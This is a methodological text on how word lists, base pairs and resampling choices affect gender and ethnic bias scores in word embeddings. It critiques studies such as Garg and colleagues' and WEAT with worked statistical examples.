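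$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of base pairs, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores from pair $i$ across the target words, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the summed scores. If the pairs' scores are unrelated, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances and alpha is 0. If the pairs rank the target words similarly, the variance of the sum is much larger and alpha approaches 1. By convention, an alpha of at least 0.7 is acceptable. Du and colleagues found alphas of at least 0.7 in most combinations of corpus, algorithm and formula, and concluded that scores are generally consistent across base pairs.

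This supports averaging, but less strongly than it seems, because alpha rises with the number of items. If all items have the same variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the formula becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

| Number of base pairs | Alpha if the average correlation is 0.1 | Average correlation needed for an alpha of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
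| 23 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 is enough to pass. The pairs also overlap a great deal. Eight appear in both singular and plural, such as boy/girl and boys/girls, five are pronouns, and ten are family words. Suppose the ten family pairs correlate at 0.5 with each other, the five pronoun pairs do the same, and all other correlations are zero. The 23 pairs would then measure at least two unrelated things, but the average correlation would be 0.11 and alpha 0.74.

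The real pairs are probably much more consistent than that. In the Google News vectors, the difference vectors of Zhang and colleagues' ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5. For words in random directions, the average correlation between the pairs' scores would also be 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.91 for ten pairs. A high alpha is therefore compatible with the frequent reversals that Zhang and colleagues found, because two single pairs can disagree about the direction of bias for a third of the words while the average of ten pairs is fairly stable.

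How stable a bias score has to be depends on the claim it supports. Alpha estimates the correlation between the average score from one list of pairs and the average from another list of the same length and kind. If the scores are normally distributed around zero, two such lists would give opposite directions of bias for about a quarter of the target words at an alpha of 0.7, and for about 14% at 0.91. An acceptable alpha may therefore be enough for a correlation across many occupations, but not for a claim about a single word such as "surgeon".

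Alpha also fails to detect when one base pair shifts every score towards women by the same amount, even though many occupations may cross zero as a result. Kappa counts those crossings, which is another reason it indicates less agreement than alpha. Du and colleagues averaged the scores over 32 training runs before calculating alpha to isolate the effect of the base pairs, so a researcher with a single set of vectors should expect a somewhat lower value.

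Above all, alpha only compares the words already on the list. Half of the 20 words that Garg and colleagues use for each gender are family words, such as "son" and "daughter". (The printed list for women also includes "femen", presumably a slip for "females", but one word in 20 can't move the average far.) If family words distort the scores, they may all do so in the same way, which would make alpha high. Garg and colleagues respond to concerns about word lists by citing other sets of occupations and adjectives and intervals from resampling them, but none of these checks changes the group words. A more direct check would repeat the census regression twice, once with only the ten family words for each gender and once with only the other ten. If both halves gave a clear positive slope, the link with the census would not depend on using family words to represent women and men.

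## Changing the occupations and adjectives

Target words are easier to replace than group words, because English has only a few dozen common words for women and men but hundreds of job titles and thousands of adjectives. A claim about "occupations" or "competence" should also hold for words in the category that the study didn't use.

How much a second list adds depends on how many of its words are new. A subset of the original list is the weakest check. It can show that a result doesn't come from the words left out, but any fault in the remaining words affects both results. An overlapping list is a stronger check because some of its words are new, and a list that other people built for their own purposes is stronger still. To put numbers on this, suppose the scores of individual words were pure noise. The averages of two lists with $n$ and $m$ words, $k$ of them in common, would still have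 a correlation of

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

This is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common.

### Subsets and overlapping lists

To show that their results don't depend on the word list, Garg and colleagues repeat the census regression for Google News with 29 professional occupations, including "nurse", "engineer" and "judge". The $r^2$ is 0.595, compared with 0.499 for all 66 occupations. But they picked the 29 by hand from the original list, so the overlap alone would give a correlation of 0.66. Another regression in the appendix uses the 44 occupations that crowd workers had rated for stereotype. Its $r^2$ is 0.452, but these occupations are also a subset of the original list.

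The other 37 occupations would make a better test, since they share no words with the 29. The paper doesn't give this regression, but its printed coefficients, standard errors and likelihoods are enough to reconstruct it approximately. If men outnumber women on average in both the professions and the full list, the $r^2$ for the remaining 37 is about 0.47. The link with the census therefore seems to hold in each part of the list.

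For adjectives, Garg and colleagues point to their use of two lists, one with the 230 adjectives from the gender surveys and one with about 420 words, mostly from a website of personality traits. About 150 words are on both lists, an overlap correlation of 0.48. The larger problem is that the study uses the lists for different analyses, the 230 adjectives for the comparison with surveys and the longer list for nearly everything else, such as the shift in how texts described women around the 1960s and 1970s. One can't tell whether a result depends on the list without running the same analysis on both.

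### The trend in words for competence

Garg and colleagues also compiled 28 adjectives for competence, such as "clever" and "logical", and 25 for physical appearance, such as "ugly" and "fashionable". The competence words come mostly from a guide to writing recommendation letters and an online thesaurus, and the appearance words from websites that teach vocabulary. Since the 1960s, the competence words have become more associated with women, which Garg and colleagues call encouraging, while the appearance words show no significant trend.

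However, one significant trend and one non-significant trend don't show that the two trends differ. That requires a test of the difference. Dividing each slope by its $t$ value gives its standard error, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.00183^2+0.00211^2}=0.0028.$$

The table gives the results per decade. The appendix gives the slopes to only one significant figure, so these values were also calculated from the printed intercepts and likelihoods.

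| | Competence | Appearance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards women per decade | 0.00545 | 0.00235 | 0.0031 |
| 95% interval | 0.0018 to 0.0091 | −0.0018 to 0.0065 | −0.0024 to 0.0086 |
| $t$ | 2.97 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| p | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The data are therefore compatible with the same trend in both lists, or with a trend several times as steep in the competence words as in the other list.

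These calculations treat each score as a separate observation, but the same words recur in every decade. The competence regression has 112 data points from only 28 words. The estimated errors could be too large because lasting differences between words, such as "shrewd" always leaning further towards men than "intuitive", add scatter unrelated to the trend. They could also be too small because a shift in the group vectors in one decade moves all 28 scores together, and the regression counts that one shift as 28 pieces of evidence. A better analysis would calculate one slope per word and compare the 28 competence slopes with the 25 appearance slopes, so that shifts affecting both lists equally would cancel out.

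There is some evidence of such a general shift. In the same SGNS vectors, the predicted score of an occupation with equal numbers of women and men rose from −0.043 in the 1960s to −0.028 in the 1990s, or 0.005 per decade, which is almost exactly the rate for competence words. The predicted score of an adjective at the midpoint of the survey ratings also rose, by about 0.003 per decade between the 1970s and the 1990s. Books may have begun to mention women in a wider range of contexts, which would bring many kinds of words closer to words for women. The trend in competence words could be part of that change, and doesn't necessarily reflect a new view of women's intelligence.

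Garg and colleagues also extrapolate the trend and estimate that competence words would be equally close to women and men a little after 2020. The printed coefficients give a date nearer 2031. Varying only the slope within its 95% interval gives dates from about 2008 to the 2140s, so the forecast has little value. Garg and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory and recommend that a fuller analysis start from externally validated lists.

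### Lists from other researchers

In *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, Bhatia and Bhatia kept the historical corpus, group words and distance formula of Garg and colleagues, but took their traits from three scales that psychologists had developed to study gender stereotypes. The best known is the Bem Sex-Role Inventory of 1974, which has traits like "assertive" for men and "compassionate" for women. Bhatia and Bhatia registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to choose lists that suited the result.

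They found that gender bias in traits weakened over the twentieth century, mainly because of changes in traits stereotyped as feminine, and in personality traits rather than physical ones. The result for physical traits is consistent with Garg and colleagues' appearance words, which showed no clear trend. Only four of the ten physical traits ("muscular", "gorgeous", "beautiful" and "pretty") are among the 25 appearance words, which gives an overlap correlation of 0.25. The result for feminine traits is hard to attribute to a general shift towards women, because these traits became less closely associated with women.

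The study is a weaker check on the competence trend. The scale that separates out cognitive traits has only two masculine ones, "analytical" and "mathematical". Bhatia and Bhatia changed only the traits, and even kept "femen" in the list for women, so any fault in the corpus or the group words would affect both studies. They also point out that the same fall in a bias score can come from a change in the trait's vector or in the vectors for "man" and "woman".

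*School, Studying, and Smarts* (Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell, 2023) tracked six stereotypes related to education in 200 million words of American print media from 1930 to 2009. Words for intelligence became more masculine, the opposite of the competence trend, while words for school and studying became more feminine. The study differs from Garg and colleagues' in corpus and period as well as word list, so the contradiction doesn't prove that their result is an artefact of their list. Still, "competence became less masculine" is not a safe general claim. Words for unintelligence also became more masculine, which a growing belief in male intelligence would not explain. A gender association with intelligence words may therefore be weak evidence of whether writers consider men or women more intelligent.

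Broader contrasts seem to be more consistent. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* covers more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television for children and adults. The researchers chose stereotypes, such as the contrast between work and home, on theoretical grounds and found them consistently across these texts.

### Larger lexicons in the association test

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, reran several of Caliskan and colleagues' association tests with longer word lists from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories. For example, the LIWC category "work" replaced the short list of career words, and "positive emotion" and "negative emotion" replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words. They used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

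All the directions stayed the same. European-American names were closer to positive emotion than African-American names were, male names were closer to work and female names to family, and mathematics and science were closer to words for men than the arts were. Because LIWC predates these tests and serves other purposes, this is good evidence that the directions don't depend on Caliskan and colleagues' short lists.

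Sutton and colleagues then kept the work and family categories but replaced the original names with a much longer list of baby names from the web. The gap between male and female names almost disappeared. One possible reason is that the original names, which came from a psychological test, are unusually clear examples of male and female names. Another is that the long list contains many rare names with poor vectors, or names that also have other meanings. The first explanation would make the original result less general, while the second would only mean that the new list is worse. One could distinguish between them by repeating the test with only the baby names that are frequent in the corpus and belong overwhelmingly to one gender.

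They also independently checked the link between bias scores and employment. Using 62 occupations from British statistics, they found a correlation of 0.57 between an occupation's gender association and the share of men doing the job (later in the paper they give it as 53%). With what appear to be the same GloVe vectors, the correlation for Garg and colleagues' 66 occupations and American data was only 0.32. The link therefore has the same direction with other occupations, other gender words and another country's workforce, but its strength is uncertain. With lists this short, the difference between 0.57 and 0.32 could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, treating the lists as independent).

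### Circular and ambiguous words

Garg and colleagues leave out "fireman" and "mailman" because the titles themselves are gendered. But their longer adjective list includes "masculine", "manly", "boyish", "maternal" and "paternal". These words make a finding partly circular because they are linked to one gender by definition. "Maternal" is among the ten adjectives most associated with women in six of the nine decades, and ranks first in the 1980s and 1990s. Its presence there is not evidence of a stereotype, though its rise in the ranking may reflect how writers discussed motherhood.

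Circular words don't always push a score in the expected direction. In the 1980s, "masculine" was the third most woman-associated adjective. Writers probably use it most when they discuss gender, and those discussions often concern women. Removing a handful of these words from a list of 420 would hardly change the average score, but it would change the printed lists of top adjectives, which readers are most likely to remember. Published scales don't solve the problem, since the Bem inventory includes "masculine" and "feminine".

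Other words are ambiguous. "Honorable" is among the top three adjectives for men in every decade, and Garg and colleagues use it in their introduction as an example of a stereotype. "The Honorable" is also a title for judges and members of Congress, nearly all of whom were men for most of the century, so the association could come largely from the title. On the competence list, "sage" can be a herb, "luminous" usually describes light, and "venerable" has more to do with age than ability. On the appearance list, "pretty" is often an adverb, as in "pretty good", and "strong" can describe an argument or a smell.

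"Conductor" can mean someone who works on a train or leads an orchestra, and Garg and colleagues exclude it and "smith" from their regressions. They name "conductor" only as an example of words with several meanings, so readers can't tell whether they also excluded "mason", "baker" or "weaver", which are surnames like Smith. "Secretary" covers both office workers and members of a government, so the results for it are little evidence of bias about typists. In the Google News vectors, it is the occupation that leans furthest towards men relative to its share of women workers, and Sutton and colleagues found it among the occupations most associated with men. It also has the third-strongest association with Asian surnames in Google News, just behind "official", perhaps because of news reports about Chinese party secretaries.

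Matching words to census categories creates another problem. Garg and colleagues reduced the census titles to single words by hand, so chemical and electrical engineers both count as "engineer", and chemists count as both "chemist" and "scientist". The data points for "chemist" and "scientist" are therefore not fully independent.

A list can also measure something broader than its label. Most of Garg and colleagues' "outsider" adjectives are general insults, such as "greedy", "cruel" and "deceitful", though a few, such as "barbaric" and "bizarre", suggest strangeness. The declining association with Asian surnames could therefore mean that texts portrayed Asians less as outsiders, or that they became less hostile to Asians in general. Scoring insults unrelated to foreignness, such as "lazy" and "stupid", would help distinguish these explanations.

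### Singular, plural and capital letters

The smallest change to a target word is to alter its form. Zhang and colleagues compared the bias direction of 230 professions from their list in Google News with that of each word's plural, capitalised and all-capitals forms. With "she" and "he" as the base pair, "surgeon" leans towards men under the cosine association, but "surgeons" leans towards women. The table shows the kappa between the original form and each variant, averaged over the ten base pairs.

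| Variant | Cosine association | RIPA | Neighbourhood metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural ("surgeons") | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| First letter capital ("Surgeon") | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| All capitals ("SURGEON") | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

About 27% of professions change direction when their names are made plural (a kappa of 0.46), roughly as many as when a researcher switches from one base pair to another. The neighbourhood metric is more stable, probably because the two forms of a word share many neighbours. Traits can also change direction, even with the neighbourhood metric. With the pair woman and man, it places "compassionate" closer to men and "compassionately" closer to women.

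The capitalised variants are less worrying than the plurals. Words in all capitals come mostly from headlines and are rarer, so they are poor substitutes for the ordinary form. But "surgeons" names the same job as "surgeon", and most researchers would accept either on a list of occupations. The singular often refers to a particular person, so "he" or "she" may follow it, while the plural is more common in general statements about the profession. If the two forms lean towards different genders, a researcher has no good basis for saying which way the word leans. Averaging their scores would reduce the problem.

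### Whether the words on a list belong together

Du and colleagues tested six lists of eight words from Caliskan and colleagues' association tests, on topics such as mathematics, science and family. They used Cronbach's alpha again, this time treating the target words as the items and the 23 base pairs as the respondents. Most lists reached the conventional threshold of 0.7. The mathematics list had high values in vectors from the AskScience forum, but in vectors from AskHistorians its values were low and varied widely with the algorithm and the formula.

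A likely reason is that historians use some of these words in other senses. The list includes "numbers", which on a history forum may refer to the size of an army, and "addition", which may appear in the phrase "in addition". The same list can therefore work in one corpus and fail in another.

A high alpha shows that the words' scores change in the same way when the base pair changes, but not that the words lean towards the same gender. Suppose one word scores 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 with three base pairs, and another scores −0.14, −0.12 and −0.10. Alpha is 1, the highest possible value, although the first word always leans towards women and the second always towards men. Their average is zero, which describes neither word. Researchers who report the average for a topic should therefore also show the scores of the individual words.

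### When two lists are fair alternatives

Two lists are fair alternatives if people who know the subject but haven't seen the scores would accept either as a list for the concept. To judge this, they need the concept to be defined. "Competence" could mean intelligence, as with "clever" and "logical", or effectiveness at work, as with "efficient" and "capable". If a trend appears with the first kind of word but not the second, it may be a real finding about intelligence rather than an artefact.

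Each word must also have the intended meaning in the corpus and period under study, which a researcher can check by reading a sample of sentences that contain it. Both lists should exclude words that are gendered by definition, and the lists should be similar in frequency, grammatical form and tone. Replacing "clever" with "sagacious" keeps the meaning but introduces a much rarer word with a noisier vector, and replacing words of praise with words of criticism could change the score for reasons unrelated to competence.

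If bias scores are to be correlated with census data, the occupations in both lists should cover a similar range of gender proportions. A list made up almost entirely of jobs done by men would give a low $r^2$ even if the underlying link were just as strong. In that case, the slope is a better basis for comparison.

When two suitable lists overlap, the words that appear only in the second give the most informative result. For example, if the longer adjective list of Garg and colleagues shows a shift in the 1960s and 1970s, one could repeat the analysis with the roughly 80 survey adjectives that are not on that list.

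## Confidence intervals from resampled words

The word bootstrap uses only the original word list, so it is easier than building a second list and deciding whether that list is a fair alternative. The researcher redraws words from the original list at random, recomputes the result and sees how much it changes. This takes seconds and requires no retraining. Garg and colleagues cite confidence intervals of this kind partly to answer the concern that their results depend on particular words.

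### Redrawing the words

For the average score of $n$ target words, the procedure is:

1. Compute the bias score of each word once.
2. Draw $n$ words at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Average the scores of the words drawn, counting a word twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

The standard deviation of these averages is the bootstrap standard error. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% percentile interval. The scores themselves never change, only how often each word counts. For a simple average, a formula gives the standard error without any simulation:

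$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $\bar s$ the average. Simulation is more useful for medians, correlations and other results that have no simple formula.

To get a confidence interval for a regression slope, the researcher resamples whole occupations, so that each bias score stays with its census figure, and fits a new line to each resample. The slopes of these lines give the interval. For a confidence band around the original line, the researcher records the heights of the new lines at each point along the horizontal axis and takes percentiles of those heights.

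Such a band shows the uncertainty of the line, not the range in which occupations fall. In the Google News comparison with the census, the reported likelihood implies that individual occupations scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Near the middle of the plot, a 95% band should extend only about 0.008 on either side of the line, so most occupations lie outside it.

When the same words appear in several decades, as in the regression for competence adjectives, the researcher should resample whole words and keep all of each word's scores together. Resampling individual data points would treat "clever" in the 1960s and "clever" in the 1970s as unrelated words.

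### Percentile intervals and standard-error bands

Plots often show a narrower band that extends one standard error either side of the estimate. If the bootstrap averages are roughly normally distributed, this band covers about 68% of them, and a 95% interval is almost twice as wide. One of the time-series functions in the plotting library seaborn drew the narrower band by default, according to notebook.community's tutorial *Plotting statistical timeseries data*. Seaborn's own guide, *Statistical estimation and error bars*, points out that a band built from standard errors is always symmetrical, while a percentile interval adapts to skewed data.

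Garg and colleagues use both kinds. The band in their scatter plot of occupations against census figures is a 95% interval. The bands in their plots of trends over time, for women's and Asian Americans' occupations, the outsider adjectives, and Islam and terrorism, show one standard error. They describe their intervals as "tight", but readers who want to judge the trends at the usual 95% level have to double the width of these bands.

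The trend for women's occupations passes that test easily. The printed regressions imply that the average score rose from about −0.061 in the 1950s to about −0.033 in the 1990s, with a standard error of roughly 0.003 in each decade. The rise is less uncertain than the two bands suggest, because the same occupations appear in both decades and their scores correlate at 0.71, so much of the word-specific variation cancels out. Allowing for this correlation, the rise is about 0.028, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.023 to 0.033.

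Overlap between two bands is a poor guide to whether the estimates differ. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the p-value for the difference is 0.16 when their one-standard-error bands just touch and 0.006 when their 95% intervals just touch. Redrawing the words repeatedly and computing both averages from each draw gives an interval for the difference itself.

Garg and colleagues describe their intervals as bootstrapped but also as coming from "random subsets" of the words, which is a different procedure if that means drawing $m$ of the $n$ words without replacement. The spread of the averages would then be about $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$ times the bootstrap standard error. Subsets of half the list would give the same spread as the bootstrap, but subsets of 90% would give only a third of it. The captions also don't give the number of draws. According to the readme for the study's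 public code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes*, `create_final_plots_all.py` makes the final plots, so anyone repeating the analysis should look for these settings there.

The readme also corrects the paper's description of the historical vectors, which were trained only on text from COHA, not on COHA and Google Books combined. Foreign books in Google Books therefore could not have influenced the trends, but each decade's vectors are based on much less text than the paper implies.

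### An example with eight words

Suppose eight adjectives have the scores −0.06, −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.06, where a negative score means the word leans towards men. The average is −0.010. The table gives its uncertainty with all eight words and after dropping the one that scored 0.06. The 95% bootstrap interval here is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The last column uses Student's $t$ distribution, the textbook method for small samples.

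| | Average | Bootstrap standard error | One-standard-error band | 95% bootstrap interval | 95% $t$ interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight words | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.022 to 0.002 | −0.034 to 0.014 | −0.041 to 0.021 |
| Without the last word | −0.020 | 0.009 | −0.029 to −0.011 | −0.038 to −0.002 | −0.044 to 0.004 |

With all eight words, the bootstrap interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no lean. Dropping only the last word puts the entire interval below zero, and a researcher could then report a significant lean towards men. The average moves away from zero and the scatter falls, which narrows the interval. Dropping the first word instead would leave an average of only −0.003.

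The bootstrap gives some warning of this, because about a third of the draws don't contain the last word. The chance of missing it eight times in a row is $(7/8)^8=0.34$. But the researcher can't tell from the interval which word is responsible without dropping each word in turn and looking at the individual scores. An unusual score justifies removing a word only if it has a cause such as a second meaning in the corpus, because a researcher who removes inconvenient words can make almost any list significant.

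The $t$ interval includes zero in both rows, so even the seven-word result is not significant by the more cautious method. The bootstrap makes intervals too narrow when there are few words, because it divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when measuring scatter and because 1.96 is too small a multiplier. The $t$ interval is 29% wider than the bootstrap interval for eight words but only about 2% wider for 76 occupations, so this problem affects short lists of adjectives much more than long lists of jobs.

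### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap measures uncertainty only from differences between the scores on the list. An error that shifts all the scores by the same amount is invisible to it. Suppose the score of word $i$ is

$$s_i=\mu+g+e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $e_i$ is peculiar to the word and $g$ is an error common to all the words. If $e_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $g$ has standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$, but the bootstrap reports only about $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

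Longer lists make the omission more serious. With $\sigma=0.035$ and $\tau=0.01$, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.012 for eight words, instead of the full 0.016. For 76 words, it gives 0.004 instead of 0.011. Adding words shrinks the interval towards zero, but the common error stays the same. A tight interval from a long list may therefore omit the larger part of the uncertainty.

Much of the error common to all the target words comes from the group vectors they share, which depend on the group words, the training run and the choice of documents. The document bootstrap and GloVe-V measure parts of that uncertainty, but redrawing target words measures none of it. The correction about COHA matters here because chance differences between runs and samples of documents tend to be larger in smaller corpora.

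The interval also can't account for words that nobody listed. In the example, no draw can have an average below −0.06 or above 0.06, however extreme the missing words are. More importantly, if the person who made the list chose especially clear examples of a stereotype, every draw comes from those words, so the interval is centred on the wrong value and more draws won't correct it.

Repeated words can make a list seem to hold more information than it does. Garg and colleagues print "monstrous" twice in their list of 20 outsider adjectives, and "violence" and "death" twice each in their list of 48 terrorism words. Unless the code removes the repeats, the bootstrap counts each copy as a separate word. The terrorism list also includes "terror", "terrorism", "terrorist", "execute" and "execution". Such related words share many contexts, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated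 words.

### Whether a word list is a random sample

A confidence interval is normally calculated from a random sample of a larger population. Calculating one from a word list treats the words as a sample of all the words the researcher could have used. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the best-known case for treating words this way in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), which concerns experiments on people rather than embeddings.

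Suppose an experimenter finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that allows only for differences between people can show that other people would probably also recognise these nouns faster, but not that people recognise nouns faster in general, because these 20 may happen to be easy. Clark argued that if researchers want to draw conclusions about a language, their tests must treat both the people and the words as random samples.

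His solution combines two test statistics. $F_1$ compares the effect with the variation between people, and $F_2$ compares it with the variation between words. A lower bound for a test that allows for both is

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}.$$

If $F_1$ is 10 and $F_2$ is 3, the result is 2.3, which is lower than either. A large effect across people therefore can't compensate for a weak effect across words.

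The argument also applies to embedding studies, even though they have no experimental subjects. A score that barely changes over 32 training runs may still depend on the target words, so a claim about "adjectives" needs an error bar that allows for other adjectives. It is inconsistent to resample the adjectives but not the group words if the researcher wants a conclusion about women rather than about 20 particular words for women.

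However, researchers rarely draw their words at random. They choose words that seem typical, are frequent enough and have few other meanings. No formula can measure how a hand-picked list differs from the population it is supposed to represent, and often nobody has defined that population.

How much this matters depends on the list. The occupations in Garg and colleagues come from census titles, and there may not be many other common one-word job titles to add. When a random sample of $n$ words makes up a large part of a population of $N$, the ordinary standard error should be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. If there were only 100 suitable titles, a random 76 of them would have about half the ordinary standard error, so the bootstrap interval would be too wide for those 100. The 28 competence words are a less favourable case because they may overrepresent the vocabulary of recommendation letters,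 so their interval could be in the wrong place.

The word bootstrap is still useful as a measure of sensitivity. A wide interval shows that the result depends heavily on which of the listed words are included, which is a good reason to doubt it whether or not the list is a random sample. A narrow interval is weaker evidence, because it supports a claim about other words only if they resemble those on the list.

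### The permutation test in WEAT

WEAT calculates its p-value by redistributing the target words between the two sets. It does not resample the words, so the p-value does not check whether the result depends on the word list, though it is easy to mistake for such a check.

The eight scores from the example show how the permutation test differs from the bootstrap. Suppose the first four belong to technical words and the last four to caring words. The averages are −0.0375 and 0.0175, a difference of 0.055. There are 70 ways to divide eight words into two labelled sets of four, and none gives a larger difference in the same direction. The one-sided p-value includes the observed division, so it is 1/70, or about 0.014. The permutation test is therefore significant for these eight words, although their overall average is compatible with zero.

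The two results are compatible because the bootstrap interval shows whether the words as a whole lean towards men, while the permutation test checks whether the two sets differ. If every score rose by 0.05, the overall average would be 0.040, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.064. The list would then lean clearly towards women, but the permutation test would give the same p-value.

This is one reason a single WEAT score is hard to interpret. A large difference could mean that the two sets lean in opposite directions, or that both lean the same way and one does so more strongly. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) therefore reports the result at three levels of detail: the usual comparison of two target concepts, an effect size for each target concept separately, and the individual associations behind each effect size.

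The permutation test also doesn't show how large the difference is likely to be with other words. One can estimate this by redrawing words within each set and recomputing the difference each time. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.015 and an approximate 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.085. Both methods keep the attribute words fixed, so a different set of attribute words could still reverse the result. Antoniak and Mimno observe that bias studies sometimes include permutation tests but rarely compare distinct sets of words.

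### Resampling both lists

The word bootstrap can include the group words if each round resamples both lists. The researcher draws target words as before, separately draws group words with replacement, computes new group vectors from the drawn group words, and scores the drawn target words against them. For gender, it is best to draw base pairs, so that "mother" and "father" enter or leave together. Otherwise one round could compare mostly pronouns for women with mostly family words for men. Surnames have no natural partners, so each group's list has to be drawn separately.

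The calculation is simplest for the cosine association, where the overall score is an average over a table with a row for each of $n$ target words and a column for each of $m$ base pairs. The standard error of that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the spread between target words, $\sigma_G$ is the spread between base pairs, and $\sigma_R$ is the remaining variation in single cells of the table. Redrawing only the target words leaves out the $\sigma_G$ term, which doesn't shrink as the list of target words grows.

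Suppose there are 76 occupations and 10 base pairs, with $\sigma_T=0.03$, $\sigma_G=0.02$ and $\sigma_R=0.03$. Redrawing only the occupations gives a standard error of 0.0036, but the full standard error is 0.0073, so the 95% interval should be about twice as wide. The base pairs differ less from each other than the occupations do, but there are so few of them that their differences average out less. Two-way resampling slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts the last term about three times, but in this example that raises the standard error only to 0.0074.

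Clark's problem of what counts as a random sample applies to group words too. Redrawing surnames is easiest to defend, since a list of 20 stands for thousands of names that could have been on it. English has only a few pronouns, and a researcher may have good reason to prefer "she" and "he" to "niece" and "nephew" as group words, yet about a third of the draws will leave out any given pair. One compromise is to draw pronouns and family words separately, so that every draw contains the same number of each.

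Each draw can also pick one of several sets of vectors trained with different random seeds, so that the interval includes variation between training runs. Training each set on a bootstrap sample of the documents would add uncertainty from the text. The interval then reflects all four sources of uncertainty, but it still can't correct for a word list that represents the wrong concept.

### A Bayesian model of single distances

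Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that all the methods above average over one list first and then treat the averages as data. In WEAT, a word's score is an average over perhaps 16 cosines, and the test does not account for whether those cosines were similar or widely scattered. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make the same objection to Garg and colleagues, who average over the words in each group.

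They simulated the problem with two sets of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words. All 256 cosine distances between them came from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so there was no bias. They deliberately picked an unusual sample from the results, with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. When they tested the raw distances, the two sets of target words differed significantly in their distance to one set of attributes ($p=0.02$) but not to the other ($p=0.22$), and a plot showed no clear pattern. They conclude that averaging the distances before testing creates false confidence.

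The simulation doesn't support that conclusion well. They report that about 38% of samples without bias had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, but the model they describe gives about 1%. An effect size $d$ is equivalent to a correlation of $d/2$ between a word's score and its set, and a correlation of 0.635 among 16 words is rare by chance. An effect of 1.81, which Caliskan and colleagues found for names with career and family words, would occur in one or two samples in a million. When all the scores come from the same distribution, the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time, as it should, whether or not the scores are averages. The two tests on raw distances also don't compare the two differences, as WEAT does.

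Their point about effect sizes is stronger. WEAT divides the difference in cosine by the standard deviation of the averaged scores, which in this simulation is 0.04, half that of the raw distances. An effect size of 1.27 is therefore a cosine difference of only about 0.05, or 0.6 standard deviations of the raw distances. Longer attribute lists average out more of the scatter, so the same cosine difference produces a larger effect size.

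Averaging can also create false confidence in a way the simulation leaves out. Real cosines are not independent, because each attribute word contributes to the score of every target word. If one attribute word happens to lie close to a whole set of target words for an unrelated reason, all the scores in that set rise together. The permutation test treats this as a systematic difference between the sets, even though it might not appear with a different attribute word.

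Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model of the single distances. For religion, they use 15 group words, such as "rabbi", "church" and "quran", and 11 stereotype words, such as "greedy" and "violent", which make 165 pairs. Each pair is either "associated", if the stereotype concerns that religion, or "different", if it concerns another. They add neutral words, such as "hamburger", and words for ordinary human attributes as controls. The model estimates an average distance from each group word $w$ to each kind of word. For the associated stereotypes, it is

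$$\text{distance}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(a_w,\sigma),\qquad a_w\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\bar a,\sigma_a),\qquad \bar a\sim\mathrm{Normal}(1,\,0.3).$$

The other three kinds have the same structure. The last expression is the prior, which describes which values are plausible before we see the data. It is centred on 1, the cosine distance between unrelated vectors, and is wide enough to allow much closer associations.

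The middle expression links the group words. When a word has only a few distances, the model pulls its estimate towards the overall average $\bar a$. With $n$ distances, the word's own average gets a weight of roughly

$$\frac{n\sigma_a^2}{n\sigma_a^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\sigma_a$ are equal and a word has four distances, its own average counts for four fifths of the estimate. This makes extreme results from short lists less likely. The model produces a probability distribution for each quantity, summarised by the narrowest interval that contains 89% of the probability.

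They applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. In all three, words for a religion were not systematically closer to that religion's stereotypes than to those of other religions. In the Reddit vectors, gender words were much closer to gender-stereotyped words (a distance of about 0.6) than to neutral ones (about 0.9), but the distance was nearly the same for stereotypes of the same gender and of the opposite one. They conclude from such results that the short word lists in common use usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

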